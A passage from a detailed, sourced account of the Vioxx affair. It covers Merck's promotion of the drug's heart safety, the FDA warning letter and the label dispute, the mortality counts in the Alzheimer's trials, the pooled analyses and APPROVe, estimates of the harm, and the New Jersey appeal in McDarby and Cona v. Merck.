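In June Merck applied to add the VIGOR results to the label. In August it asked the FDA for a faster review, saying a standard review would delay "important safety information" for prescribers, by which it meant the stomach results. The FDA refused because the maker of Celebrex had filed a similar application and the agency wanted outside advisers to look at both.

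### The Cardiovascular Card

Doctors soon began asking Merck's sales representatives whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. On 28 April 2000, about two weeks after Scolnick's "agony" email, Merck gave them a folding pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card to help them answer. According to the card's figures, which left out the VIGOR trial, patients on Vioxx were 11 times less likely to die than patients on older NSAIDs, and 8 times less likely to die of cardiovascular causes.

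The figures came from trials that Merck had run before the drug's approval, mainly to test pain relief. Waxman found that Merck had printed no counts of deaths and no statistical tests. Fewer than 300 patients in those trials had taken 50 mg of Vioxx a day for more than six months, while about 4,000 had taken that dose in VIGOR. Merck also appears to have overstated how much data it had. The card gave a total of 3,595 patient-years, but the conference abstract behind it covered 3,595 patients treated for an average of 5.5 months, which is about 1,650 patient-years.

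The rates of cardiovascular death were 0.1 on Vioxx, 0.8 on older NSAIDs and 0 on placebo. Too few people had died for these comparisons to be reliable. If the rates were per 100 patients or patient-years, 0.1 means at most five deaths among everyone on Vioxx. Taken at face value, the figures would also make Vioxx infinitely more dangerous than a placebo. In 2005 an FDA medical reviewer told committee staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors such comparisons. Merck's early trials had found similar rates of clotting events on Vioxx and older NSAIDs, so the company could fairly have told doctors that those trials had shown no difference, but it had no good evidence of an eightfold advantage.

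John Braun, a family doctor whose patient later sued Merck, testified that representatives showed him the card three or four times after VIGOR. He took it to mean that Vioxx was safer than a placebo. He knew about VIGOR's heart results, but representatives had told him that naproxen's protective effect explained them.

### The FDA's reviewers and outside advisers

Shari Targum of the FDA thought VIGOR could not settle whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, but she still wanted doctors to know about its heart results. In *Brian Deer on Vioxx*, the journalist quotes her as writing that it was "difficult to imagine" putting VIGOR on the label without describing those results, including in the Warnings section.

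In late December 2000 the FDA asked Merck to pool its longer trials and compare Vioxx separately with placebo, naproxen and other NSAIDs. Merck replied on 8 January that the risk of clotting events on Vioxx was similar to the risk on placebo and on NSAIDs other than naproxen. The New Jersey judges pointed out that heart attacks, considered separately, were more common on Vioxx than on those other NSAIDs, and that Merck did not discuss this. The judges gave no counts, so the difference may have been small.

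On 31 January, Scolnick prepared Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, and its head of North American sales and marketing, David Anstice, for the advisory committee's February meeting. He warned that the FDA would never let them fully dismiss the possibility that Vioxx was partly responsible. Five days later, in the email saying he was no longer worried, he recalled being "sick at the thought we might be doing harm to patients".

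At the meeting on 8 February, Merck presented a pooled analysis of all its Vioxx trials. The FDA's statistician, Li, objected that the trials differed too much to combine. The committee concluded that doctors should know about VIGOR's "excess of cardiovascular events in comparison to naproxen" and recommended putting the data on the label. It also thought the meaning of the finding was unclear and wanted more research. Scolnick congratulated Merck's team for making "them look like grade d high school students".

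Merck issued a press release the same day about the "excellent safety profile" of Vioxx. In it, Merck said that trials in 30,000 patients had shown "no difference" in cardiovascular events between Vioxx, other NSAIDs and placebo. One of these trials was ADVANTAGE, in which heart attacks had been more common on Vioxx than on naproxen.

### What representatives could say about VIGOR

On 9 February, the day after the committee asked for doctors to be informed, Merck sent its sales staff a bulletin telling them, in capital letters, not to start discussions about the committee or VIGOR. If a doctor asked, they were to say they could not discuss the study because it was not on the label, offer to pass on a written question, and turn to the Cardiovascular Card.

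Merck had some reason for caution, because VIGOR's stomach result was not yet on the label either and the FDA could have objected if representatives had promoted it. But Waxman pointed out that FDA rules allowed representatives to discuss evidence of a danger even when the label did not mention it. Merck also applied its reasoning inconsistently, since the death rates on the card were not on the label.

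Merck called doctors' concerns "obstacles" and wrote answers to them in an "Obstacle Response Guide". Representatives were to tell doctors worried about heart attacks that Vioxx could not replace aspirin, because it does not affect platelets and so "would not be expected to demonstrate reductions" in heart attacks. All of this was true, but it did not address whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, which was what the doctors wanted to know.

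Doctors who wrote to Merck with questions did not always get a clearer answer. In March 2001 Merck's medical department sent one of them the card's mortality table without the placebo column. That August it told another doctor in a letter that the rate of cardiovascular events was 0.4%, or 0.5% counting late reports. Anstice admitted at trial that this was the rate of heart attacks alone. With high blood pressure and other conditions included, the rate was 14.6%.

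### The summer of 2001

In April 2001 the FDA told Merck that it could approve a revised label but first needed the data from ADVANTAGE, a trial Merck had finished a year earlier. Scolnick thought that handing over the data "was not wise". He said the trial's numbers were too small and feared that reviewers would "data dredge", or search through the results until something looked bad. Small trials can give false reassurance as well as false alarms, and Merck had been using trials smaller than ADVANTAGE to reassure doctors for a year.

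The *New York Times* reported on the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial on 22 May. Merck responded with a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx" and a letter telling doctors that the drug was safe. It also told representatives to show doctors the card again and read out the death rates, "Vioxx .1 vs. NSAIDs .8 vs. Placebo 0".

In August three cardiologists examined VIGOR and other trials in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (Mukherjee 2001). They urged caution in prescribing COX-2 inhibitors to people at risk of heart disease and called for a trial designed to measure the danger. Merck wrote to doctors again, criticizing the article's data and defending the safety of Vioxx. Braun had read the article but found Merck's letter reassuring.

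Within Merck, Scolnick agreed that a heart trial was needed. On 13 September he listed the studies he considered essential for each of the company's drugs, and for Vioxx he named only a trial of cardiovascular outcomes. The same day, Anstice left a voice message for the sales force: "To understand VIGOR you must understand Naproxen is cardioprotective." Anstice was presenting as fact a claim that a trial might have confirmed or refuted.

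### The FDA's warning letter

The FDA sent Merck a warning letter four days later. It had reviewed the May press release, statements by sales representatives and telephone talks that a doctor gave for Merck, and found the promotion "false, lacking in fair balance, or otherwise misleading". It called the press release's headline "simply incomprehensible" given VIGOR's results, and noted that it had already objected once to Merck's safety claims about Vioxx.

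The FDA called the naproxen hypothesis "a possible explanation" and said that no one knew the exact reason for the difference. California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads* quotes the agency's view that "the situation is not at all clear". The FDA objected that Merck had not told doctors that the explanation was hypothetical, or that there was another reasonable explanation, that Vioxx might promote clotting. Merck had given the FDA both explanations in March 2000, so it could have met this standard by telling doctors the same thing.

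The FDA ordered Merck to stop the promotion and write to doctors to correct it. Merck said that the doctor's talks had broken company policy and that it no longer used him as a speaker. In November it wrote to the doctors who had attended the talks. These steps addressed the complaint about the speaker but not the one about the press release, which Merck itself had written. On 1 October Merck also tightened its sales instructions, telling representatives to refuse almost every question about VIGOR and, if asked about the FDA's letter, to say that Merck stood behind the drug's cardiovascular safety.

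### From "Warnings" to "Precautions"

The dispute over the label was largely about where the heart results should go. On an American drug label, the Warnings section was more prominent than the Precautions section and covered more serious dangers. In July 2001 Merck's planners estimated how the choice would affect sales. They assumed as a baseline that the labels of all COX-2 inhibitors would list heart effects under Precautions. They expected sales in 2006 to be 50% lower if the effects appeared under Warnings instead, and 25% higher with a milder label that did not mention clotting.

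Merck's forecast is evidence that the choice of section was more than a technicality, because the company expected many doctors to stop prescribing Vioxx if they saw the same information under Warnings. Companies make such forecasts routinely, though, and this one does not prove that money decided Merck's position.

When the FDA sent Merck a draft label with a heart warning on 15 October, Scolnick told Anstice that "we will not accept this label". Merck could refuse because, as Waxman explains, the FDA and the manufacturer had to agree on label changes. They negotiated for about six months.

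| | FDA draft, October 2001 | Merck's counter-proposal | Final label, April 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section | Warnings | Precautions | Precautions |
| Patients singled out | People at risk of clotting events, including those with high blood pressure or heart failure | People at risk of clotting events | People with a history of ischaemic heart disease |
| VIGOR | Heart attack risk "five-fold higher" on Vioxx | Risk of clotting events "significantly different" | Risk of clotting events "significantly higher" on Vioxx (45 people compared with 19) |
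| Other trials | ADVANTAGE, described as consistent with VIGOR | Early trials, described as showing similar rates | Two trials in Alzheimer's disease; the significance of the findings "is unknown" |

Merck got the label section it wanted and the inclusion of the Alzheimer's trials, which the FDA had at first wanted to leave out until they were complete. Merck also kept out a graph of how the risk grew over time, which FDA officials had called the best way to show the data. The FDA prevailed on the wording of VIGOR's result, so the label described the risk as higher on Vioxx rather than lower on naproxen, and did not credit naproxen with protecting the heart. The agency also refused to add the early trial data that representatives had been showing doctors on the card for two years, because it found the data "not adequately informative".

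Merck then used the new label in its sales scripts. In 2003, when researchers Merck had funded found more heart attacks on Vioxx than on Celebrex, the company told its sales representatives not to bring up the study. If a doctor asked about it, they were to point to the label and say that the significance of the heart findings was unknown. The label did say this about three earlier trials, but the doctor would have been asking about new evidence.

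Vioxx sales still reached $2.5 billion in 2003. Waxman attributed this partly to Merck's promotion. Many doctors may also have read about the risk and thought Vioxx worth prescribing anyway. Braun's testimony suggests that the wording did matter to some doctors. After April 2002 he stopped giving Vioxx to a patient with ischaemic heart disease, but he kept prescribing it to John McDarby, who was elderly and diabetic but did not have that diagnosis.

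### The heart trial that Merck never ran

Merck took steps towards the trial that Scolnick wanted. In early 2002 it was negotiating with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston over VALOR, a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo in people who had recently had acute heart trouble. In February Merck sent Harvard Medical School a letter of intent, but it never ran the trial.

The public record does not clearly explain why Merck did not run a heart study. Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline* says that executives rejected one in May 2000 because "the implied message is not favorable", but a law firm's chronology is a weak source for such a damaging quotation. Gilmartin testified that Merck had no obligation to run one. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006), Merck's researchers had decided that comparing Vioxx with a placebo would be unethical.

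That objection makes sense for people with painful arthritis, who would have gone months without relief. It does not apply to Scolnick's design of April 2000, in which the comparison group would have taken Tylenol. Merck also evidently did not think the objection ruled out VALOR. Merck had other long placebo-controlled trials under way, including the one that led to the withdrawal in 2004, but had designed them to answer other medical questions.

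### Merck's defence and the Martin report

Merck's main defence was that it had given the results to the people responsible for judging them. In the PBS interview *Merck CEO Ray Gilmartin*, Gilmartin said that the company had submitted VIGOR to the FDA and that the data had gone into the label. Michael Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called its marketing "balanced and accurate". Gilmartin's point is largely true and counts against the idea that Merck concealed the trial, but it does not support Heinley's claim. The FDA could tell that the promotion was misleading because it had the data, while doctors had only the promotion and the published paper until the label changed two years later.

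After the withdrawal, Merck's board asked six of its outside directors to investigate. They hired John Martin, a former federal judge who worked at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. His team spent 20 months and about $21 million of Merck's money, and interviewed 115 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. In September 2006 Martin reported that management had "acted with integrity". He found "no basis" for the claim that senior officials had knowingly endangered patients to protect profits.

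He was more critical of the marketing. FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"* says he faulted press releases and sales materials for being unclear about heart safety or giving too little context. He also described a marketing employee's list of "36 Physicians to Neutralize", which suggested ways to turn critics into advocates, such as "show me the money". He found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged or condoned this.

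Merck paid for the report, which is the obvious objection to it. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer who was not involved in the Merck litigation, told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers in Martin's position are "not paid to be impartial". Martin's colleague Mark Goodman said that no one had directly asked the team about conflicts of interest, though professional ethics would have required them to raise any, according to Claims Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). William Bowen, who chaired the directors' committee, replied that Merck had no influence on the findings and that Martin had reached unfavourable conclusions in an earlier investigation for him. The report's criticism of the marketing also suggests that it was more than a whitewash.

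Its account of what managers believed is harder to accept in full. The blog Pharma-Mkting quotes Martin's conclusion that no senior Merck scientist believed Vioxx promoted clotting until the 2004 trial results arrived. Part of his evidence was that Scolnick, Gilmartin and others said they or their relatives had taken the drug until its withdrawal. Their statements are some evidence that they were sincere, and Scolnick's relief in February 2001 is consistent with that. But Martin's conclusion does not fit Scolnick's emails of March and April 2000, in which he called the heart events "mechanism based" and wanted a trial of 20,000 people to find out what was happening. Anstice also overstated the naproxen hypothesis himself, so junior sales staff were not the only ones who did.

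The report is therefore useful evidence that Merck's leaders did not sell a drug they were sure was dangerous. It is much weaker evidence on whether Merck warned doctors adequately. Managers who believe a drug is safe can tell doctors so without disclosing that they know the evidence leaves the question open. A failure-to-warn claim does not require proof that the manufacturer was sure of the danger, and a New Jersey jury found for McDarby on that claim five months before Martin reported.

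## The other trials and the withdrawal of 2004

In February 2001 Merck said that its trials of Vioxx in 30,000 patients had shown no difference in heart attacks, which made VIGOR look like an exception that naproxen could explain. ADVANTAGE tested that claim by repeating the comparison with naproxen under more ordinary conditions. Trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory also tested it, but they compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not affect their results.

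### ADVANTAGE and the papers drafted at Merck

In ADVANTAGE, more than 5,500 people with osteoarthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen for twelve weeks. The Vioxx dose was 25 mg a day, half that in VIGOR, while the naproxen dose was the same. Patients could also take low-dose aspirin. The lower Vioxx dose, the short duration and the aspirin should have made a heart risk harder to detect. When Villalba reviewed the data for the FDA in November 2001, she still found a trend towards more serious clotting events on Vioxx. The New Jersey Appellate Division quotes her as calling the trend "of concern" for those reasons. She found no overall safety advantage for Vioxx over naproxen in either ADVANTAGE or VIGOR, judging by deaths, hospital admissions and serious adverse events.

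Few people have heart attacks in any twelve weeks, so one death classified differently could visibly change the result. In *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a philosopher's critique of ghostwriting in medicine, McHenry (2010) writes that Merck's staff debated the death of one woman in the ADVANTAGE trial, and that the 2003 paper on the trial left out some of the deaths. The paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, told a reporter that Merck "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial", wrote the first version of the paper and sent it to him for editing. Asked about the woman's death, he said, "I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me."

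Other Vioxx papers were produced in much the same way. In 2008 Joseph Ross and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) on Merck documents from the lawsuits. According to HealthDay's summary of their findings, Merck employees wrote manuscripts, and the company often recruited academics as first authors. American Medical News (2008) reported that Merck also hired outside consultants to write studies without revealing their role. Merck said the charges were "false, misleading or lack context".

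Merck was not unusual in this. McHenry cites a British parliamentary committee's estimate that more than half of published clinical trials may be ghostwritten. It makes sense for the scientists who ran a trial to draft the report, and an academic who checks the data and revises the draft has earned credit as an author. But Lisse, by his own account, relied on Merck for the heart data, and VIGOR's outside authors did not know about the three missing heart attacks. Doctors who trusted such papers because a professor had signed them were therefore relying mostly on Merck's word about heart safety.

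### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck ran these trials to test whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The largest, protocol 078, gave 1,457 people over 65 with mild cognitive impairment either 25 mg of Vioxx or a placebo for up to four years. Protocol 091 gave the same treatments for a year to 692 people who probably or possibly had Alzheimer's. Merck stopped a third trial, protocol 126, in March 2001 because protocol 091 had shown no benefit. In protocol 078, people on Vioxx were more likely to develop Alzheimer's than people on placebo.

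Merck's managers thought the safety results would help them. In an email of April 2001, Scolnick suggested sending the FDA the Alzheimer's data, which he called "much more supportive" than ADVANTAGE. The day before, one of Merck's statisticians had finished a memorandum reporting 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo in protocols 078 and 091. It is unclear whether Scolnick had seen the memorandum, and he may have been thinking only of heart attacks and strokes.

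In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) compared that memorandum with the safety update Merck sent the FDA in July 2001. In the update, Merck reported 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and concluded that the deaths did not point to "a specific increased risk".

| Count | Deaths, Vioxx | Deaths, placebo | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
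|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, April 2001: protocol 091 | 13 of 346 | 3 of 346 | 4.43 (1.26 to 15.53) |
| Internal, April 2001: protocol 078 | 21 of 723 | 9 of 732 | 2.55 (1.17 to 5.56) |
| Internal, April 2001: both | 34 | 12 | 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77) |
| Sent to the FDA, July 2001: protocol 091 | 14 of 346 | 8 of 346 | 1.75 (0.74 to 4.12) |
| Sent to the FDA, July 2001: protocol 078 | 15 of 721 | 9 of 729 | 1.69 (0.74 to 3.83) |
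| Sent to the FDA, July 2001: both | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 1.72 (0.95 to 3.11) |

The internal ratios are hazard ratios, which resemble relative risks but account for when each death happened. Merck's statistician adjusted them for age and sex. The ratios for the FDA figures are plain relative risks calculated from the counts. Chance was an unlikely explanation for the extra deaths in the internal count, but it remained a possible one for those in the count sent to the FDA.

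### Why the two counts differ

The statistician used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop taking the tablets. An on-treatment analysis counts only what happens while patients are taking the tablets or soon afterwards, in this case within 14 days of the last dose. Suppose a woman on Vioxx develops heart failure, stops taking the tablets and dies six weeks later. Only the intention-to-treat analysis would count her death in the Vioxx total. If a drug makes people ill enough to stop taking it, an on-treatment analysis will miss some of the deaths it causes.

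An on-treatment analysis is worth running too, because when a harm ends as soon as people stop the drug, the months they spend off it dilute the difference between the groups. Psaty and Kronmal accept that on-treatment counts may then be better at finding the harm, but they want companies to report intention-to-treat results as well. Merck's plan for the safety data in the Alzheimer's trials specified an intention-to-treat analysis, but Merck gave the FDA a different one, although it later defended VIGOR's cut-off date as pre-specified.

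Psaty and Kronmal mostly describe the FDA figures as an on-treatment count, but their table shows that this accounts for only part of the gap. In protocol 078, the on-treatment count lowered the number of deaths on Vioxx by six and left the placebo number unchanged. In protocol 091, Merck instead counted deaths for three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. With either change alone, deaths on Vioxx would still have been more than twice those on placebo. Together, the changes brought the ratio down to 1.72. Counting for longer is reasonable in itself, but it is hard to see why Merck would lengthen the period in one trial and shorten it in the other.

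The FDA noticed the deaths anyway. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trials' safety board and ethics committees knew about them and had considered whether protocol 078 should continue. Merck replied that protocol 078 had no safety board and that it had not told the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety problem. It called the differences "small" and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Yet slides for an internal meeting that November had shown about two and a half times as many deaths on Vioxx across all three Alzheimer's trials combined. The excess was statistically significant by either method of counting, so the choice of method could no longer explain Merck's confidence.

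Protocol 078 continued for about two more years, during which another 20 people on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without a detailed analysis. In 2008 it told American Medical News that it had provided complete mortality data, which does not address the complaint that the data came two years late.

Lawyers for Vioxx patients had paid Kronmal as an expert witness, though the counts from 2001 are Merck's own. Kronmal also analysed the final data himself and found 57 deaths on Vioxx and 29 on placebo. Heart disease accounted for 21 of the deaths on Vioxx and 6 on placebo, while cancer deaths were about equal. Heart disease therefore explains roughly half of the excess. Most of the rest came from a mixture of other causes, which would not obviously follow from FitzGerald's clotting hypothesis. In protocol 078, 12 people died more than 48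 weeks after they had stopped treatment, and 11 of them had been on Vioxx. It is hard to attribute deaths so long afterwards to a painkiller, so chance may have made the drug look somewhat more lethal than it was.

Doctors learned little of this from the journals. The 2004 paper on protocol 091 reported 9 deaths on Vioxx and 2 on placebo and called them "non-drug related". The paper on protocol 078 came out in 2005, after the withdrawal, and 8 of its 11 authors worked for Merck. It reported the deaths during and after treatment. Neither paper included a statistical test of the deaths, and both concluded that patients had generally tolerated Vioxx well.

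### What pooled trials showed, and when

When individual trials have too few events to be informative, researchers can pool their results. Merck scientists and academic co-authors published pooled analyses in 2001 and 2003 and found no excess of clotting events on Vioxx compared with placebo or with NSAIDs other than naproxen. The 2001 analysis covered 23 trials, including two of the Alzheimer's trials, but Psaty and Kronmal point out that it did not report deaths from all causes.

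In November 2004, five weeks after the withdrawal, Peter Jüni of the University of Berne and colleagues published a pooled analysis in *The Lancet* that reached the opposite conclusion. KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* summarized the study and reactions to it. Jüni's team combined 18 trials in 25,273 patients with arthritis or back pain, adding them in the order their data became available to see when the danger first became clear. By the end of 2000, the data included 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk on Vioxx was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Later trials hardly changed that estimate. The team concluded that Vioxx should have left the market several years earlier.

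Merck called the study "not comprehensive or new" and said it had left out two important trials. Moan (2005), in *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?"), made the case for Merck's Norwegian company in more detail, arguing that Jüni's team had combined data that do not belong together statistically. He also quoted the Swedish medicines regulator, which had found that before APPROVe, the trial that led to the withdrawal, no controlled data suggested that Vioxx differed from placebo in its risk of heart attack.

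This objection has some force. Jüni's team included only patients with long-term muscle and joint conditions, which ruled out the Alzheimer's trials, and much of the excess came from trials that compared Vioxx with naproxen, above all VIGOR. Against placebo alone, the relative risk was 1.04, but its confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so the placebo trials still could not rule out a threefold risk, just as they could not in 1998. The team did more damage to Merck's position by combining 11 studies of patients' records and finding that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far short of the 80% that the naproxen hypothesis needed. If naproxen did so little, Vioxx was probably responsible for most of the difference between the two drugs.

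A 2009 analysis in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* avoided the problem of naproxen by using only the 30 placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx. It counted clotting events together with deaths from any cause. According to HealthDay, their combined rate by December 2000 was 118% higher on Vioxx than on placebo, though this was based on few events. With more data, the excess fell to 35% by June 2001, when it reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was 43% by September 2004.

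Merck replied in a letter in The Irish Times, *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'*, that the authors were paid consultants to the patients' lawyers, had no new data and had used unreliable methods. The payment is a reason to read the analysis carefully. Counting every death also gives a lot of influence to the Alzheimer's trials, where the deaths had a puzzling mixture of causes. But the lack of new data hardly helps Merck, because the authors were arguing that the company could have done the same calculation years earlier with its own trials.

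### APPROVe and the withdrawal

APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) tested whether Vioxx could stop polyps, growths that sometimes become cancerous, from coming back in the large bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) describes the trial, which compared 25 mg of Vioxx a day with a placebo over three years in 2,587 people with a history of such polyps. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

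Moan rejected the suggestion that Merck had found the heart risk by accident. He wrote that after VIGOR, Merck had planned to study the risk by combining APPROVe with two other long placebo-controlled trials: VICTOR, in 7,000 people with colon cancer, and ViP, on preventing prostate cancer in more than 15,000 men. Both trials appear in Merck's 2005 *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*. The plan partly answers the charge that Merck never ran a heart trial, since some 25,000 people would have given a reliable result. But ViP was due to last six years, and Scolnick had wanted an answer in April 2000.

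In APPROVe, 46 people on Vioxx had a confirmed clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke, in 3,059 patient-years, compared with 26 on placebo in 3,327. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). For every 140 or so people who took Vioxx for a year, one more had such an event than would have on placebo.

The trial's independent safety board stopped it early. Merck learned of the results on 23 September 2004 and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September. Moan said Merck believed it could have kept selling the drug with the new results on the label, but chose not to because the data raised questions and patients had other treatments. The decision took a week, whereas changing the label after VIGOR had taken two years.

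### The claim about the first 18 months

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, it said the risk had appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Many patients had taken the drug for less time than that. If Merck was right, Vioxx had not caused their heart attacks, so the claim became important in the lawsuits.

Few early events supported the conclusion that the added risk appeared only after 18 months. The original APPROVe paper backed it with a statistical test of whether the relative risk changed over time, but the paper described a different test from the one that was run. The test it described did not give a significant result. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that removed the statements about 18 months.

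John Baron of Dartmouth Medical School and colleagues published the final analysis in 2008, including events after people had stopped treatment. Heart attacks, strokes, or deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes affected 59 people in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. HealthDay reports that the relative risk stayed broadly the same over time. The researchers had heart data for only 84% of the participants, and the trial was too small to show what happened in the first weeks or months. It gave no good reason to think 18 months of use was safe, but it did not show that a few weeks of use was dangerous.

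### What patient records could have shown

Doctors' computer records list the drugs people received and the illnesses they later had. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British records to work out how soon such data could have exposed Vioxx's cardiovascular risk. It examined Vioxx users in two ways.

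First, the researchers matched 3,218 people who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. The risk of these events was 18% higher in people with a recent prescription for Vioxx than in those who had stopped more than six months earlier. The researchers also analyzed only the data available at each anniversary of the drug's launch, and found a significant difference after three years.

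They also compared each patient with the same patient at an earlier date, a method called a case-crossover design. If Vioxx triggers heart attacks, people should be more likely to have been taking it in the three months before the attack than in earlier three-month periods. This comparison cancels out anything about a person that does not change, such as sex or genes. It showed an 83% higher risk overall. The result was already significant after two years, in May 2001, when the estimated ratio was 3.94 (confidence interval 1.88 to 8.25).

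The two-year result is probably too optimistic. While prescriptions for a new drug are rising, people are more likely to be taking it now than six months ago, whether or not they have a heart attack. This inflates the ratio, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. The matched comparison, which avoids this problem, took a year longer to show the risk. It also bears on Merck's 18-month claim, because the risk was clearly higher, by 28%, in people who had taken Vioxx continuously for three to six months. For shorter use, any increase was small and could have been chance.

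Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found an even earlier signal in records from four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during Vioxx use as at other times. But they did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and people with arthritis already have more heart attacks. They also noted that researchers may wait six months to a year for such data.

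Even so, the records did far better than the usual warning system, in which doctors and patients report suspected side effects. Patadia and colleagues found no signal in the World Health Organization's database of these reports until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened while Vioxx was still on sale. Heart attacks are common in older people, and few doctors would have suspected a painkiller before the risk was in the news.

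VIGOR had already raised concern before any of these signals could have appeared. The records would have been most useful for testing Merck's explanation, because researchers can use them to make comparisons that do not involve naproxen and to study naproxen by itself. Wayne Ray, a professor of preventive medicine, studied naproxen in the records of Tennessee Medicaid patients. In January 2002, three months before the new label, he reported no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

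### Estimates of the total harm

No one can count the heart attacks that Vioxx caused, because they look the same as heart attacks with other causes. Researchers estimate the number by multiplying the extra risk by the number of users, and the results depend heavily on how long they assume people took the drug.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues give the largest figure, a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiply 16 extra events per 1,000 patients, from APPROVe, by 80 million users. But people in APPROVe took Vioxx daily for up to three years, while many ordinary users took it for a few weeks or months. At APPROVe's rate of 0.72 extra events per 100 patient-years, the 80 million users would have had to take the drug for more than two years each to have 1.3 million extra events. If they took it for three months on average, they would have had about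 144,000.

Gøtzsche (2011), in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, estimates that Vioxx caused about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths in the United States alone. According to McHenry, David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, estimated up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal. The totals are close, but the estimates of deaths differ widely because the implied death rate is about one in ten in Gøtzsche's figures and at least one in three in those McHenry quotes.

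*The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of hospital admissions, found that stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on sale and followed the rise and fall in prescriptions for Vioxx and Celebrex. Admissions for appendicitis and pneumonia showed no such pattern. This correlation cannot separate the effects of the two drugs or rule out other causes. Hospitals were also adopting more sensitive blood tests in those years, which would have increased heart attack diagnoses but would not explain why admissions fell when prescriptions did.

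## McDarby and Cona v. Merck: liability for a label the regulator had approved

In May 2008 the Appellate Division, New Jersey's intermediate appeals court, ruled on Merck's appeals against two Vioxx verdicts. Merck had given the FDA the results of the VIGOR clinical trial within weeks of its end, and the FDA had approved both labels that Vioxx carried while it was on sale. The judges had to decide whether a jury could still find that Merck had failed to warn doctors and, if so, what Merck should pay.

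### The two patients and the verdicts

John McDarby took 25 mg of Vioxx a day for arthritis in his hands and knee from March 2000 until April 2004, when he had a heart attack and broke his hip at age 75. He had diabetes, was slightly overweight and took low-dose aspirin after a brief loss of vision that might have been a minor stroke. He had seen Merck's television advertisements, but testified that he relied on his family doctor, John Braun, to judge whether the drug was safe. Thomas Cona also took Vioxx for arthritis and had a heart attack.

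One jury in Atlantic County heard both cases in 2006. It found that Merck had not adequately warned Braun and that Vioxx had contributed substantially to McDarby's heart attack, but it did not find that the drug had caused Cona's. Both men had also sued under New Jersey's Consumer Fraud Act, which lets buyers recover three times what a deception cost them, plus lawyers' fees. The jury found for both men on that claim, deciding that Merck had made misleading statements to prescribing doctors about the heart risk and had intentionally left out material information, though it cleared Merck of "unconscionable commercial practices".

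| Award | McDarby | Cona | Result of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for failure to warn | $4.5 million | None | Upheld |
| Punitive damages | $9 million | None | Reversed |
| Consumer fraud damages, after tripling | $11,904 | $135 | Reversed |
| Lawyers' fees for the consumer fraud claims | $1.6 million | $2.27 million | Reversed |

Cona had paid $45 for his Vioxx and admitted that it had eased his pain. His lawyers' fees were nearly 17,000 times his award.

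### Whether a warning would have changed the prescription

The trial judge ruled that a proper warning would have stopped Braun from prescribing Vioxx to McDarby. She thought this was clear enough to decide without the jury.

Braun prescribed many painkillers, so Merck's representatives visited him at least twice a week. He testified that they told him Vioxx was safe for patients at risk of heart trouble as long as those patients kept taking aspirin. Asked whether he would have given McDarby the drug if Merck had told him it could increase the risk of a heart attack, he answered, "Of course not." McDarby was already old, male and diabetic, and Braun asked, "why would I give him another risk factor?"

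Merck objected that Braun should instead have been asked how he would have reacted to an accurate warning. In 2000 or 2001, it argued, such a warning would have described an association between Vioxx and heart attacks, since no one had proved that the drug caused them. The New Jersey Appellate Division dismissed this as a "linguistic quibble". That seems too hasty, because Braun had kept prescribing Vioxx even though he knew about VIGOR and had read the 2001 journal article that raised the possibility of clotting.

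The judges answered that Braun had heard about those findings together with Merck's reassurances. When Merck restricted the drug in 2002, he followed the restriction, so he would probably have followed an earlier one. Even so, the trial judge could reasonably have let the jury decide.

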